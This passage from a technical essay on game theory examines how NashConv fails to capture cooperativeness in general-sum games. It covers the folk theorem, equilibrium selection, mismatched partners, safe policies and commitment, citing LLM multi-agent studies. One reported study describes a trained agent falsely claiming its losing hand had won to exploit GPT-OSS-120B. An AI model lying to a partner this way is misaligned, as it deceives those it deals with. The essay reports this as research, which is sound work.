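which rearranges to 4δ² − δ − 2 ≥ 0, and holds for δ of about 0.84 or more. In the other rounds the agent needs only a δ of 1/2 to stay, and the partner, which has the better side of the arrangement, needs only about 0.37. NashConv is therefore 0 for δ above about 0.84. The averages approach 1.5 for the agent and 4 for the partner as δ approaches 1.

| Pair | Average payoffs, for δ near 1 | Total | Lower payoff | NashConv per round |
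|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unconditional defectors | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two grim-trigger players | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two unconditional cooperators | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Steady cooperation against defection every second round | 1.5, 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

In the last row, NashConv is 0 and the total payoff is 5.5 out of a possible 6, but the agent gets half of what it would get if both players used grim trigger. Whether this outcome counts as cooperative depends on the welfare measure. It is nearly optimal by total payoff, but much closer to mutual defection by the payoff of the worse-off player.

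NashConv does reflect a real weakness in unconditional cooperators. A pair of them cooperates in every round, as does a pair of grim-trigger players, so a record of their games would not distinguish the two pairs. They differ in how they would respond to defection. A grim-trigger player gets 0 once and then protects itself, while an unconditional cooperator keeps getting 0. NashConv includes what each player could gain by deviating, so it is 4 for the pair of unconditional cooperators and 0 for the grim-trigger pair. If an unconditional cooperator plays a grim-trigger player, NashConv is 2, all of it from the grim-trigger player's potential gain, because its partner would keep cooperating even when exploited.

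Unconditional defectors don't have that weakness. They are about as uncooperative as agents can be in this game, but as in the one-shot game, no partner can push a defector's average payoff below 1, which is also its security value. Two such defectors have a NashConv of 0, which would mislead someone looking for evidence of cooperativeness, but not someone checking whether a new partner could make either agent worse off.

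### The folk theorem

In any game, a low NashConv guarantees at least a little about payoffs in the evaluated profile. Player i could always switch to the policy that secures vᵢ, its security value, so its present payoff cannot be lower than vᵢ by more than its deviation gain. Therefore

uᵢ(π) ≥ vᵢ − NashConv(π)

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get at least 1 on average when NashConv is 0. For patient players, the folk theorem implies that zero NashConv doesn't guarantee a higher average payoff than this.

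The version in Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, uses each player's *reservation value*, the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it plays its best response. In a two-player game with randomised strategies, this equals the security value. If some mixture of actions gives every player an average payoff above its reservation value, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs, provided the players discount the future little enough.

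The proof generalises the grim trigger. The players agree on a pattern of actions that produces the chosen payoffs, using a public random signal if the pattern requires one. If one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its reservation value forever. Suppose that a departure brings at most G in extra payoff once, and then costs at least L in every later round. It doesn't pay if

G(1 − δ) ≤ δL, or equivalently δ ≥ G/(G + L)

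For any positive L, some δ below 1 is large enough. With grim trigger in the Prisoner's Dilemma, G and L are both 2, which gives the threshold of 1/2 found above.

The fourth pair is therefore one of a very large family of equilibria. Sufficiently patient players can have an equilibrium in which the agent always cooperates and the partner defects in just under two-thirds of rounds, giving the agent an average payoff barely above 1 and the partner about 4.33. They can also have equilibria with any total payoff from 2 (mutual defection) to 6 (mutual cooperation), so a NashConv of 0 doesn't narrow that range at all.

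The four-pair examples with a NashConv of 0 do not depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Game theorists rule out such threats by requiring a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which no player would want to switch even after somebody has departed from the plan. All of these examples meet that requirement. Once both players have started to defect forever, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone, so the punishment is itself an equilibrium. In some games, the simple proof can fairly be criticized for relying on threats that nobody would carry out, since punishing another player forever may hurt the punisher too.

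Fudenberg and Maskin credit James Friedman with the general form of this argument, which covers any payoffs that are better for every player than the payoffs of some equilibrium of the one-shot game. They prove that in two-player games the folk theorem holds for subgame-perfect equilibria without that restriction. With more players, they need an extra condition on the set of possible payoffs, so that the players can reward those who carry out a punishment. A stricter definition of equilibrium would therefore not, in general, make zero NashConv evidence of cooperation.

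### Language models that learn to defect

The folk theorem describes which equilibria exist, but not which ones learning agents reach. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) studies this question in language models, which might be expected to cooperate because they are trained on human writing and trained to be helpful. Pairs of models played three games, ten rounds at a time.

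One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used above. Piche and colleagues called the actions A and B, since the models' training data probably included the game under its usual name. In Split No-Comm, two players who value hats, books and balls differently each propose how much of each item to keep. In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins, worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Neither knows at first who values the coins more, so they exchange messages before making their proposals. In both splitting games, if the proposals add up to more than is available, each player gets a share proportional to its proposal.

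Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a multi-agent version of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that makes a response more likely if it earned more than comparable attempts. Each agent played against copies of itself and learned only from its own reward. Every model family learned to play greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models' payoffs started above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, the agents honestly reported how much they valued the coins, and then each proposed to take all of them.

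Piche and colleagues did not report NashConv, but in the splitting games it is 0 for two players who always ask for everything, just as it is for two unconditional defectors. Asking for more of an item never reduces a player's share of it, whatever the other player asks for, so neither can gain by asking for less. In Trust-and-Split, each of these greedy players gets five coins per round, worth 50 in one role and 5 in the other, for an average of 27.5. If they always gave all ten coins to the player who valued them more, each would average 50.

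The remedy they propose is Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had developed for small neural networks. A player's *advantage* in a round is how much better it did from that round onwards than in comparable games. Ordinary training makes agent 1's action in round t more or less likely according to its own advantage, A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

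where A²ₜ is the partner's advantage, γ is a discount factor for the training method, and β sets the weight of the new term. The sum covers agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. If those rounds went well for agent 1, the new term reinforces actions that help the partner. If they went badly, it reinforces actions that hurt the partner. An agent trained in this way can learn to return good treatment and punish bad treatment.

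Piche and colleagues used it to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, with half of the games on average against earlier versions of the agent. To isolate the effect of the new term, they also trained agents with β set to 0 and everything else unchanged. These are the average rewards per round:

| Game | With the new term | With β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.96 | 1.00 |
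| Split No-Comm | 111.38 | 83.45 |
| Trust-and-Split | 41.34 | 29.04 |

The agents in the first column cooperated, but they also limited their losses against selfish players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with each other and with an unconditional cooperator, but against an unconditional defector they lost only the first round and then defected as well. In Split No-Comm, they earned 82.0 against a greedy player's 86.5, while an unconditional cooperator earned 68.3 against the greedy player's 141.7.

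A simpler way to get cooperation is to reward each agent for the total payoff of both. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 49.9 with each other, almost the maximum. But when one of them met a greedy agent, it got 17.5 and the greedy agent got 50.6. These agents resemble the unconditional cooperators, except that exploiting them brings little gain. Replacing one of a cooperative pair with a greedy agent raised the payoff in that seat by only 0.7, while it lowered the other player's payoff by 32.4. Even a perfect exploiter could not gain much more than 5, since all ten coins in every round are worth only 55 on average. NashConv is above zero for such a pair because the agents are exploitable, but the size of the deviation gain is a poor measure of the harm to the exploited player.

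The trained reciprocators were harder to exploit than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort. When Piche and colleagues froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent against it for its own reward, the new agent learned to cooperate. When they did the same with GPT-OSS-120B, the new agent learned to exploit it. The game assigns coin values by comparing rock-paper-scissors hands, and the new agent sometimes claimed that its losing hand had won. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for less.

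These results are strong evidence that individually rewarded agents can learn to defect even when they start from a language model, since the pattern appeared across three model families and three games. The evidence for the remedy is more limited. Of the eight training runs for each game, one was unstable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and two in each splitting game ended at greedy payoffs. When Piche and colleagues tried the method on another model, Olmo3 7B, without retuning the method, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. They tested robustness only against particular opponents, and note that a worst-case guarantee is hard even to define in general-sum games.

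The successful runs could also have a higher NashConv than the failures. Two players who exactly copied each other's last move would cooperate throughout a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, but each could gain 2 by defecting in the last round, when the other can no longer retaliate. Their NashConv would be 0.4 per round, compared with 0 for two players who always defect.

Language models don't always play greedily in such games, even without special training. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. With two players, each values the whole resource at 2, pays its bid, and gets a share in proportion to that bid. When prompted to maximise their payoff in the current round only, the models converged to the Nash equilibrium, where both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. When prompted instead with an explanation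 that everyone would gain from lower bids, they lowered their bids over ten rounds and came close to the greatest total payoff.

If both bid 0.1, for example, each earns 0.9. But a player could then raise its bid to about 0.35 and earn about 1.21, so NashConv for a single round rises from 0 to about 0.61 as the players nearly double their payoffs. The prompt contributed a lot to this success, because it also advised the models to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. Yao and colleagues have shown that the models can carry out a cooperative plan, but not that they would come up with one. Their result is compatible with that of Piche and colleagues, whose models also cooperated more before training than after it.

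### Choosing the best equilibrium

It is sensible to look for the best profile among those with a NashConv of 0, but this requires a second measure because all the candidates have the same NashConv. In the Stag Hunt, the best profile would be mutual stag hunting, and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it could be a pair of grim-trigger players. Any assurance that the chosen outcome is cooperative comes from the second measure.

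Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) lists it among the standard criticisms of Nash equilibrium, because one general-sum game can have equilibria with widely different welfare. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022) presents an algorithm that lists candidate policies in decreasing order of total welfare, then checks whether adding punishments for deviating would make each one an ε-equilibrium. It uses deviation gains only to reject candidates that would not be stable. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best equilibrium.

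The choice of welfare measure matters too. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports an experiment with Deal or No Deal, in which two players negotiate over a pool of items without knowing each other's preferences. Each player values the whole pool at 10, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. The researchers trained more than 100 agents with versions of PSRO and played them against each other. Based on the results, they picked four agents: two that earned the most for themselves, one with the highest total welfare, and one with the least inequality between the players. They had 129 people play for real money against these four and a fifth agent trained by ordinary self-play.

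| Agent | Human's average | Agent's average | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First competitive agent | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Second competitive agent | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Ordinary self-play | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Highest total welfare | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Least inequality | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

People playing each other averaged 6.93. Only the agent picked for low inequality came close. It averaged more than the agent picked for total welfare, although their confidence intervals overlap. Both agents earned more for themselves than either competitive agent did. The agents also differed in how they had learned, so these results can't be attributed to the selection rule alone. But the experiment shows how much the outcome can depend on a choice that NashConv doesn't determine.

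Even the best equilibrium can be poor. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection, so players cannot select a better one. Liu and colleagues therefore ask how high the players' total payoff could be if no player could gain more than a set amount by deviating. They call the largest gain available to any player "exploitability", and let a shared random signal coordinate the players' actions. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 0.6 each, mutual defection pays 0.2 each, and a lone defector gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0.

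If neither player can gain by deviating, the players' highest possible total payoff is 0.4, from mutual defection. Allowing each a deviation gain of up to 0.1 raises this to 1.0. The players can reach it by tossing a coin to decide which of them cooperates while the other defects. Each then averages 0.5 and could get 0.6 by always defecting. Mutual cooperation brings the total to 1.2, but each player could then gain 0.4 by deviating. Allowing a gain of 0.1 per player therefore achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over mutual defection. Requiring a NashConv of exactly 0 would rule out that improvement.

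The same conflict can arise in larger games. *Configurable Mirror Descent* (2024) describes a learning algorithm that adjusts its settings to improve whichever measure the researcher chooses. When the target was social welfare instead of NashConv, the algorithm still reached approximate equilibria in a bargaining game and a trading game. In a general-sum version of Battleship, the switch raised average welfare, but NashConv no longer converged to 0.

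## Partners the agent was not trained with

Choosing a high-welfare equilibrium determines only how well its agents do with each other. In use, an agent may meet a partner that somebody else trained, and the outcome can be bad even if the partner chooses at the same time as the agent and has no more information. The partner may play its part of a different equilibrium, or it may switch to an action that lowers the agent's payoff and leaves its own unchanged.

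### Halves of different equilibria

The two drivers in the earlier example each earn 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. Suppose there are many such pairs, each pair trains separately, and half the pairs settle on the left and half on the right. Every pair has a NashConv of 0, and every driver earns 1. If drivers from different pairs then meet at random, they choose different sides about half the time, and their average payoff drops to about 1/2. A driver who tossed a coin at each meeting would also average 1/2, so the training gives no advantage with strangers.

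In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent from one near-equilibrium loses almost nothing by facing an agent from another. To find the step that fails here, suppose player 1 brings π₁ from a profile π and player 2 brings σ₂ from a profile σ. Compared with σ, player 1 has deviated, and the deviation can't have earned it more than its deviation gain in σ. Compared with π, player 2 has deviated. Therefore

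u₁(π₁, σ₂) ≤ u₁(σ) + NashConv(σ)

u₂(π₁, σ₂) ≤ u₂(π) + NashConv(π)

Both lines are upper bounds. When payoffs sum to zero, an upper bound on player 2's payoff is also a lower bound on player 1's, which gives the zero-sum guarantee. In a general-sum game, both players' payoffs can fall far below their upper bounds at once. For example, each driver's upper bound is 1, but both get 0 when they drive on opposite sides of the road.

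The drivers don't mind which side they share. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) studies games in which the players want to agree but prefer different agreements. In its asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, two people each choose a concert, and neither gets any value from going alone.

| Row, Column | Payoffs | Row's gain | Column's gain | NashConv |
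|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach, Bach | 4, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stravinsky, Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bach, Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Stravinsky, Bach | 0, 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Either concert is a reasonable choice. Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 against 4, while Stravinsky gives the worse-off player 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin that both players can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of these averages. Two developers could each choose a defensible welfare measure and train a pair of agents to a NashConv of 0, yet an agent from one pair could get nothing when matched with an agent from the other. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

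NashConv is 0 for the training pairs but 3 or 6 for the pairs in the last two rows, so computing it for the pair that actually meets would reveal the clash.

With more players, there are more ways to fail to coordinate. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in their paper on the poker program Pluribus, use the Lemonade Stand Game as an example. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, and so is any rotation of it, so there are infinitely many equilibria. Suppose three sellers share a ring road 1,200 metres long, and each earns its distance in metres from the nearest rival. Evenly spaced, they earn 400 each. If each seller independently picks one of these equilibria at random and takes its own place in it, their average earnings fall to 200, even though every seller has correctly worked out an equilibrium.

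### Stubborn and flexible agents

Stastny and colleagues tested how learning agents handle such disagreements in a repeated asymmetric concert game, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and two games in which agents collect coins on a grid. In the bargaining version of the coin game, the agents can take some coins only by reaching them together, and these coins benefit one agent more than the other. Each agent can also take certain coins alone. Always taking the shared coins maximises total payoff, while a norm that values equality lets the agent who benefits less sometimes take a coin alone.

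They used two learning methods. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent accounts for how its own behaviour will affect what the other learns. The second method is a form of tit-for-tat that trains one policy to maximise a chosen welfare measure and another to punish, then switches to the punishing policy when the partner stops cooperating.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary coin game, which have one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents typically cooperated too. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if both had learned to maximise the same welfare measure, and much worse if the measures differed. The LOLA agents had no assigned welfare measure, but in the repeated concert game some pairs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky. Each outcome was efficient for the pairs that had learned it, but an agent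 that had learned Bach failed to coordinate with one that had learned Stravinsky.

Stastny and colleagues paired tit-for-tat agents from separate training runs in the bargaining coin game and scored each pair. A score of 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two welfare measures, and 0 means cooperation broke down completely.

| First agent's norm | Second agent: total payoff | Second agent: equality | Second agent: either |
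|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two norms score 0.12 in one assignment of roles and 0.92 in the other. A likely explanation is that in the bad case each agent insists on the norm that favours it. The agent that benefits less takes a coin alone, as its norm allows, and the other punishes this as defection. With the roles reversed, one agent would tolerate the other taking a coin alone, but the other never does so.

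Stastny and colleagues' remedy is the agents labelled "either", which start with one norm and check whether a partner who behaves unexpectedly is following the other acceptable norm. If so, the agent picks again at random from the two norms; otherwise it punishes as before. Making only one player flexible in this way raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player it was.

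This flexibility can raise NashConv, as in the repeated concert game. Two patient, flexible agents soon settle on one concert, each equally likely, so Row averages about 3 per round and Column about 1.5. But Row could get nearly 4 by always choosing Bach and waiting for Column to give way, and Column could get nearly 2 by always choosing Stravinsky. These gains of about 1 and 0.5 give the flexible pair a NashConv of about 1.5 per round. Two agents that have both learned to always choose Bach have a NashConv of 0, but either would get nothing when paired with an agent that had learned to always choose Stravinsky.

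Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can fully escape this trade-off. If each agent insists on the equilibrium it prefers, the ceilings above limit each to what it would get in the equilibrium the other prefers, which is 2 for Row and 1 for Column. An agent that does better than this against a stubborn partner can't be playing its part of an equilibrium, so somebody can gain by exploiting it. (They state the ceiling for any mixed pair, but the argument works only if each agent insists on its own favourite.) "Exploit" has a mild meaning here. A flexible Row who meets a stubborn Stravinsky-goer gets 2 instead of 4, but would get 0 by being stubborn too.

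When agents from different equilibria meet, the threats that support those equilibria can make the outcome worse. Suppose that, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a grim-trigger player meets the agent from the earlier example that defects in every second round and expects steady cooperation in return. Each comes from a profile with a NashConv of 0, in which the grim-trigger player receives 3 and the other agent about 4. When they meet, the first scheduled defection sets off the grim trigger, the other agent treats the retaliation as a breach of its own arrangement, and both defect forever for a payoff of 1.

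### Separately trained agents

In the 2017 paper that gave NashConv its name, Lanctot and colleagues had already measured how much agents depend on their training partners, an effect they called *joint-policy correlation*. They ran the same training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run. If D is the average reward of pairs that trained together and O is the average for pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is (D − O)/D.

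One of their games was laser tag on a grid, in which an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. Both agents learned independently, treating each other as part of the environment. On the smallest map, pairs that had learned together scored 30.44 points between them. Pairs from different runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%, even though the agents had trained in the same way on the same map. The loss was just over 60% on the middle map and 71.7% on the largest, where agents could see less of what was going on.

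The effect almost disappeared in two other games on similar grids. The agents lost 0.3% when they only had to collect apples and 2.2% when both had to reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues presumed that these tasks required no coordination, so each policy worked regardless of the partner's policy.

Training against a variety of partners helped agents play with new ones. In laser tag, agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO scored only 5.5% to 15.0% less with partners they had not trained with than with their own. On the largest map, they scored slightly less than independent learners with their own partners (18.72 against 20.15), but far more with new partners (15.90 against 5.71).

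These experiments are good evidence that agents can overfit to a partner, but they don't isolate the effect of equilibrium mismatch. Lanctot and colleagues measured NashConv only in Leduc poker, and the independent learners in laser tag may not have been near any equilibrium, so some of the loss could come from weaknesses that the usual partner never exposed. Lanctot and colleagues did expect equilibrium policies to have the same problem, writing that responses to them would overfit to a specific equilibrium in general-sum or many-player games.

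Poker agents can perform well without a theoretical guarantee. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) describes an agent that plays an exact equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker, a game with infinitely many equilibria. Its opponents came from a class project and used methods ranging from hand-written rules to deep learning. *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2020) reports that the agent beat them, although such a strategy has no performance guarantee. Pluribus learned six-player Texas hold'em by playing against copies of itself, and beat elite professionals without adapting to their habits. Its developers, Brown and Sandholm, had no theorem to predict this, and decided that the goal in such games should be to beat strong humans consistently rather than to satisfy any particular definition of equilibrium.

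Another approach is to choose an equilibrium that suits the partners the agent will meet. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) did this for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, played without messages, in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. They trained a model of human play on 46,148 online games. On each turn, their agent approximated an equilibrium for that turn alone, assuming that everyone would play like the human model afterwards, and then played its part of that equilibrium. In 116 games with people who didn't know they were facing a program, it averaged 26.6% of the total score, compared with 14.3% for an average player. The human data probably helped by steering the agent towards conventions that its partners already followed.

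The reciprocating language-model agents that Piche and colleagues trained in 2025 coped well with unfamiliar partners such as unconditional defectors. The Concordia contest was a broader test. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 teams that built agents around the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the surrounding code, such as the agent's memory and the way it prepared information for the model.

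The agents played in text simulations in which merchants haggled over fruit, friends chose a pub, workers considered a strike, villages negotiated an alliance, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the Stag Hunt. The teams did not know the final scenarios or the other players in advance. In some scenarios, the agent joined a group that already had its own way of behaving, and in others, outsiders joined a majority made up of copies of the agent.

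The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent. Expected scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination or following conventions.

The contest has no comparable scores for the same agents with familiar partners, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from unfamiliar ones. Several participants said that their agents had done much better in the development scenarios, which suggests overfitting, but the final round changed the settings as well as the partners. The results are also dated, since the contest took place in 2024 and used a small model that sometimes produced irrelevant text. The far more capable models of late 2026 would probably score higher, but greater capability alone doesn't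 remove the problem in the concert game, where two agents can both reason perfectly and still have different views of what is fair.

### Harm that costs the partner nothing

An agent can also do badly in a game with only one equilibrium. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed games of this kind in 1972. Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, gives the following example and credits it to Aumann:

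| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

Row's payoff is listed first. For every pair of actions, one player would earn more by switching, so any equilibrium must involve randomising. If Row chooses top with probability p, Column earns 6p from left and 2p + 4(1 − p) from right. These are equal at p = 1/2. If Column chooses left with probability q, Row earns 2q + 4(1 − q) from top and 6q from bottom, which are equal at q = 1/2. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action half the time. Each player earns 3, and NashConv is 0.

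Now suppose Row keeps its equilibrium policy and Column always chooses right. Column still earns 3, because Row's policy makes left and right equally good for it. But Row earns 4 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 2. If Column always chose left, Row would average 4. Column's payoffs give it no reason to choose each half the time, so a partner that learned against Row's fixed policy could settle on any mix of left and right.

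In the three-player game Offense-Defense, an attacker could also hurt player 0 without lowering its own payoff. Here the same thing can happen with only two players, because the total payoff varies from 4 to 8.

Row could have guaranteed itself 3 by choosing top three quarters of the time, which earns 2 × 3/4 + 6 × 1/4 = 3 against left and 4 × 3/4 = 3 against right. Its security value is therefore 3, the same as its equilibrium payoff, but its equilibrium policy guarantees only 2. Column can likewise guarantee 3 by choosing right three quarters of the time, while its equilibrium policy guarantees 2.

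| Both players use | Payoffs | Guaranteed to each | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policies | 3, 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Safe policies | 3, 3 | 3 | 2 |

The safe pair has the higher NashConv because Row could gain 0.5 by always choosing top, and Column could gain 1.5 by always choosing left. Someone who ranked the two pairs by NashConv would prefer the one whose agents are easier to hurt.

The equilibrium policy is unsafe because it is designed to make the partner indifferent. Row's equilibrium probabilities depend only on Column's payoffs, while its safe probabilities depend only on Row's own payoffs. In a zero-sum game, the two calculations use the same numbers with the signs reversed.

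Tennenholtz proves that a player's equilibrium payoff equals its security value in every two-player game with two actions each where no action is dominated by another, a player's two actions never tie, and the player's safe policy involves randomising. To see why, suppose Row plays its safe policy against Column's equilibrium policy. Row gets its security value, because its safe policy gives it the same payoff whatever Column does. Row also gets its equilibrium payoff, because all of its policies give it the same payoff against Column's equilibrium policy, so the two amounts are equal. The same argument applies to Column.

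### Equilibrium or safety

Researchers disagree about whether a player in such a game should use the equilibrium policy or the safe one. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, trace the debate to John Harsanyi, who called these games "unprofitable" and argued that rational players should choose the safe policy. In an example Harsanyi discussed in 1964, player 1 earns 1.5 in equilibrium, but its equilibrium policy earns only 0.4 if player 2 switches to one particular action. A safe policy guarantees 1.5 whatever player 2 does.

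*Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) reports that Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend, though the safe policies seemed preferable to them. By 1985 Aumann found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". In experiments on such games, people sometimes favour the safe policies and sometimes the equilibrium strategies.

The case for equilibrium is that safe play isn't stable. If Column expects Row to choose top three quarters of the time, Column should always choose left, which would earn it 4.5. Row would then do better to choose bottom, and the reasoning continues until it reaches half and half. This is a good argument about what two players who can predict each other will do, but it is less persuasive as advice to a player who can't predict its partner, because the safe policy earns Row 3 however far Column follows this reasoning.

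A different objection, from Ismail, is that an action nobody would sensibly choose can completely change the safe policy. Suppose each player in the game above has a third action, called trick. Anyone who plays trick gets 0, and anyone who plays an ordinary action against it loses a tiny amount. The old equilibrium survives, because no player would give up 3 for 0. But every ordinary policy now has a worst case slightly below 0, so the safe choice is trick, and two safe players get nothing. A guarantee against every conceivable partner can therefore be worth very little if some of those partners would have to hurt themselves badly to do any harm.

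In *One for all, all for one*, Ismail (2019) proposes counting only the harm a partner would do by switching to a strategy that raises its own payoff. Under this "optimin criterion", players look for an agreement in which no player's worst case, defined this way, could improve without making another's worse. In one example, the only equilibrium gives each player 5, while another pair of actions gives each 100. A player could gain 5 by abandoning the better pair, but the partner would still get 100. NashConv is 10 for the better pair and 0 for the equilibrium, but the optimin criterion selects the better pair.

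This deals with the trick action, but not with the harm in Aumann's game. The criterion considers only profitable switches, and an equilibrium has none, so it ignores Column's switch to right, which leaves Column's own payoff unchanged. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) lets each player assign some probability to the partner behaving arbitrarily and the rest to it behaving rationally. Such an equilibrium exists in every two-player game, but it can be hard to compute, and someone has to choose the probability.

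Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that safe play can earn more than equilibrium play even when nothing goes wrong. In one of their games, which has three actions per player and a single equilibrium, two equilibrium players earn 5.75 each and two safe players earn 6.125 each. The equilibrium policy can earn as little as 2.5 against a partner who loses nothing by causing this, while the safe policy always earns at least 5.5. When the two types meet, the safe player earns 5.75 and the equilibrium player 5.625. The safe policy's advantage survives small changes to the payoffs. But in games with two actions per player, two safe players can never both do better than they would in every equilibrium. Across all symmetric three-action games in which only the ranking of the payoffs matters, neither approach does better on balance.

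They also extend the argument for safety to games with several equilibria. Any combination of safe policies gives each player at least its security value, but a combination of policies from different equilibria may not. In another of their games, one equilibrium gives the two players 4 and 2, and the other gives them 3 and 5. If they play actions from different equilibria, both get 0. If each player chooses between its two equilibrium actions with equal probability, both average 1.75, although each could have guaranteed itself 2.

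How much an agent gives up by playing safe depends on the game. Tennenholtz studied agents that choose between communication lines which slow down as more agents use them. With many agents, a safe policy could guarantee about 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff in the basic version of this problem. Playing safe does worse in the concert game. Row can guarantee itself only 4/3 by choosing Bach one third of the time, and Column can guarantee itself only 2/3 by choosing Bach two thirds of the time. If both play safe, they get exactly these payoffs. Each would do better by going to the other's favourite concert, as long as the other went there too.

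## Partners who commit first or know more

The partners in the concert game and in Aumann's game chose at the same time as the agent and knew no more than it did. Other partners have an advantage in timing or information. For example, one driver can visibly lock the steering wheel before the other decides, and one program can run a copy of another to find out how it will act. Either advantage can greatly change the agent's payoff, and a NashConv of 0 does not rule this out.

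Calculating a deviation gain means holding fixed the other players' policies and the rules of the game, including who moves when and what each player can see. This leaves out the effect of a commitment, where the partner changes its policy and the agent notices and then changes its own. Often the partner profits only from the agent's reply.

### Commitment in Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each decides whether to swerve.

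| Agent, partner | Payoffs | Agent's gain | Partner's gain | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| swerve, straight | 1, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| straight, swerve | 4, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| straight, straight | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Besides the two equilibria in the table, there is a third in which each driver goes straight half the time. Against such a driver, swerving earns (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and going straight earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so each driver gets 2 and neither can gain by switching.

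Suppose an agent trained to this mixed equilibrium meets a partner that locks its steering wheel in view of the agent. The agent's best response is to swerve, which gives it 1 and the partner 4. This outcome is also an equilibrium, so NashConv is still 0 even though the agent's payoff has halved.

The partner's deviation gain at the mixed equilibrium was 0, because going straight against an agent that keeps mixing still earns 2. Committing raises the partner's payoff by 2 only because the agent gives way. The agent doesn't need to see the partner lock the wheel, since a learner that meets the same partner repeatedly can discover the commitment by crashing.

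An agent that ignores the commitment and keeps mixing gets 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5. The partner gets 2, so committing gains it nothing, and a partner that could predict this would have no reason to commit. But the partner may commit anyway, and then the agent gets half of what it would get by swerving.

### Being watched

Now suppose the partner makes no commitment but sees the agent's move before choosing its own. The agent still swerves half the time and goes straight half the time. The partner goes straight when the agent swerves and swerves when the agent goes straight. Each averages 2.5, up from 2, because they no longer crash one time in four.

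An agent that knows the partner reacts quickly can do better still. It goes straight every time, the partner swerves every time, and the agent gets 4. The partner gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have got if it couldn't see the agent's move, because reacting to that move in effect lets the agent commit first.

| Situation | Agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Both mix, and neither sees the other's move | 2 | 2 |
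| Partner commits to going straight, agent swerves | 1 | 4 |
| Partner commits to going straight, agent keeps mixing | 0.5 | 2 |
| Partner sees the move of an agent that mixes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Partner sees the move, and the agent knows it | 4 | 1 |

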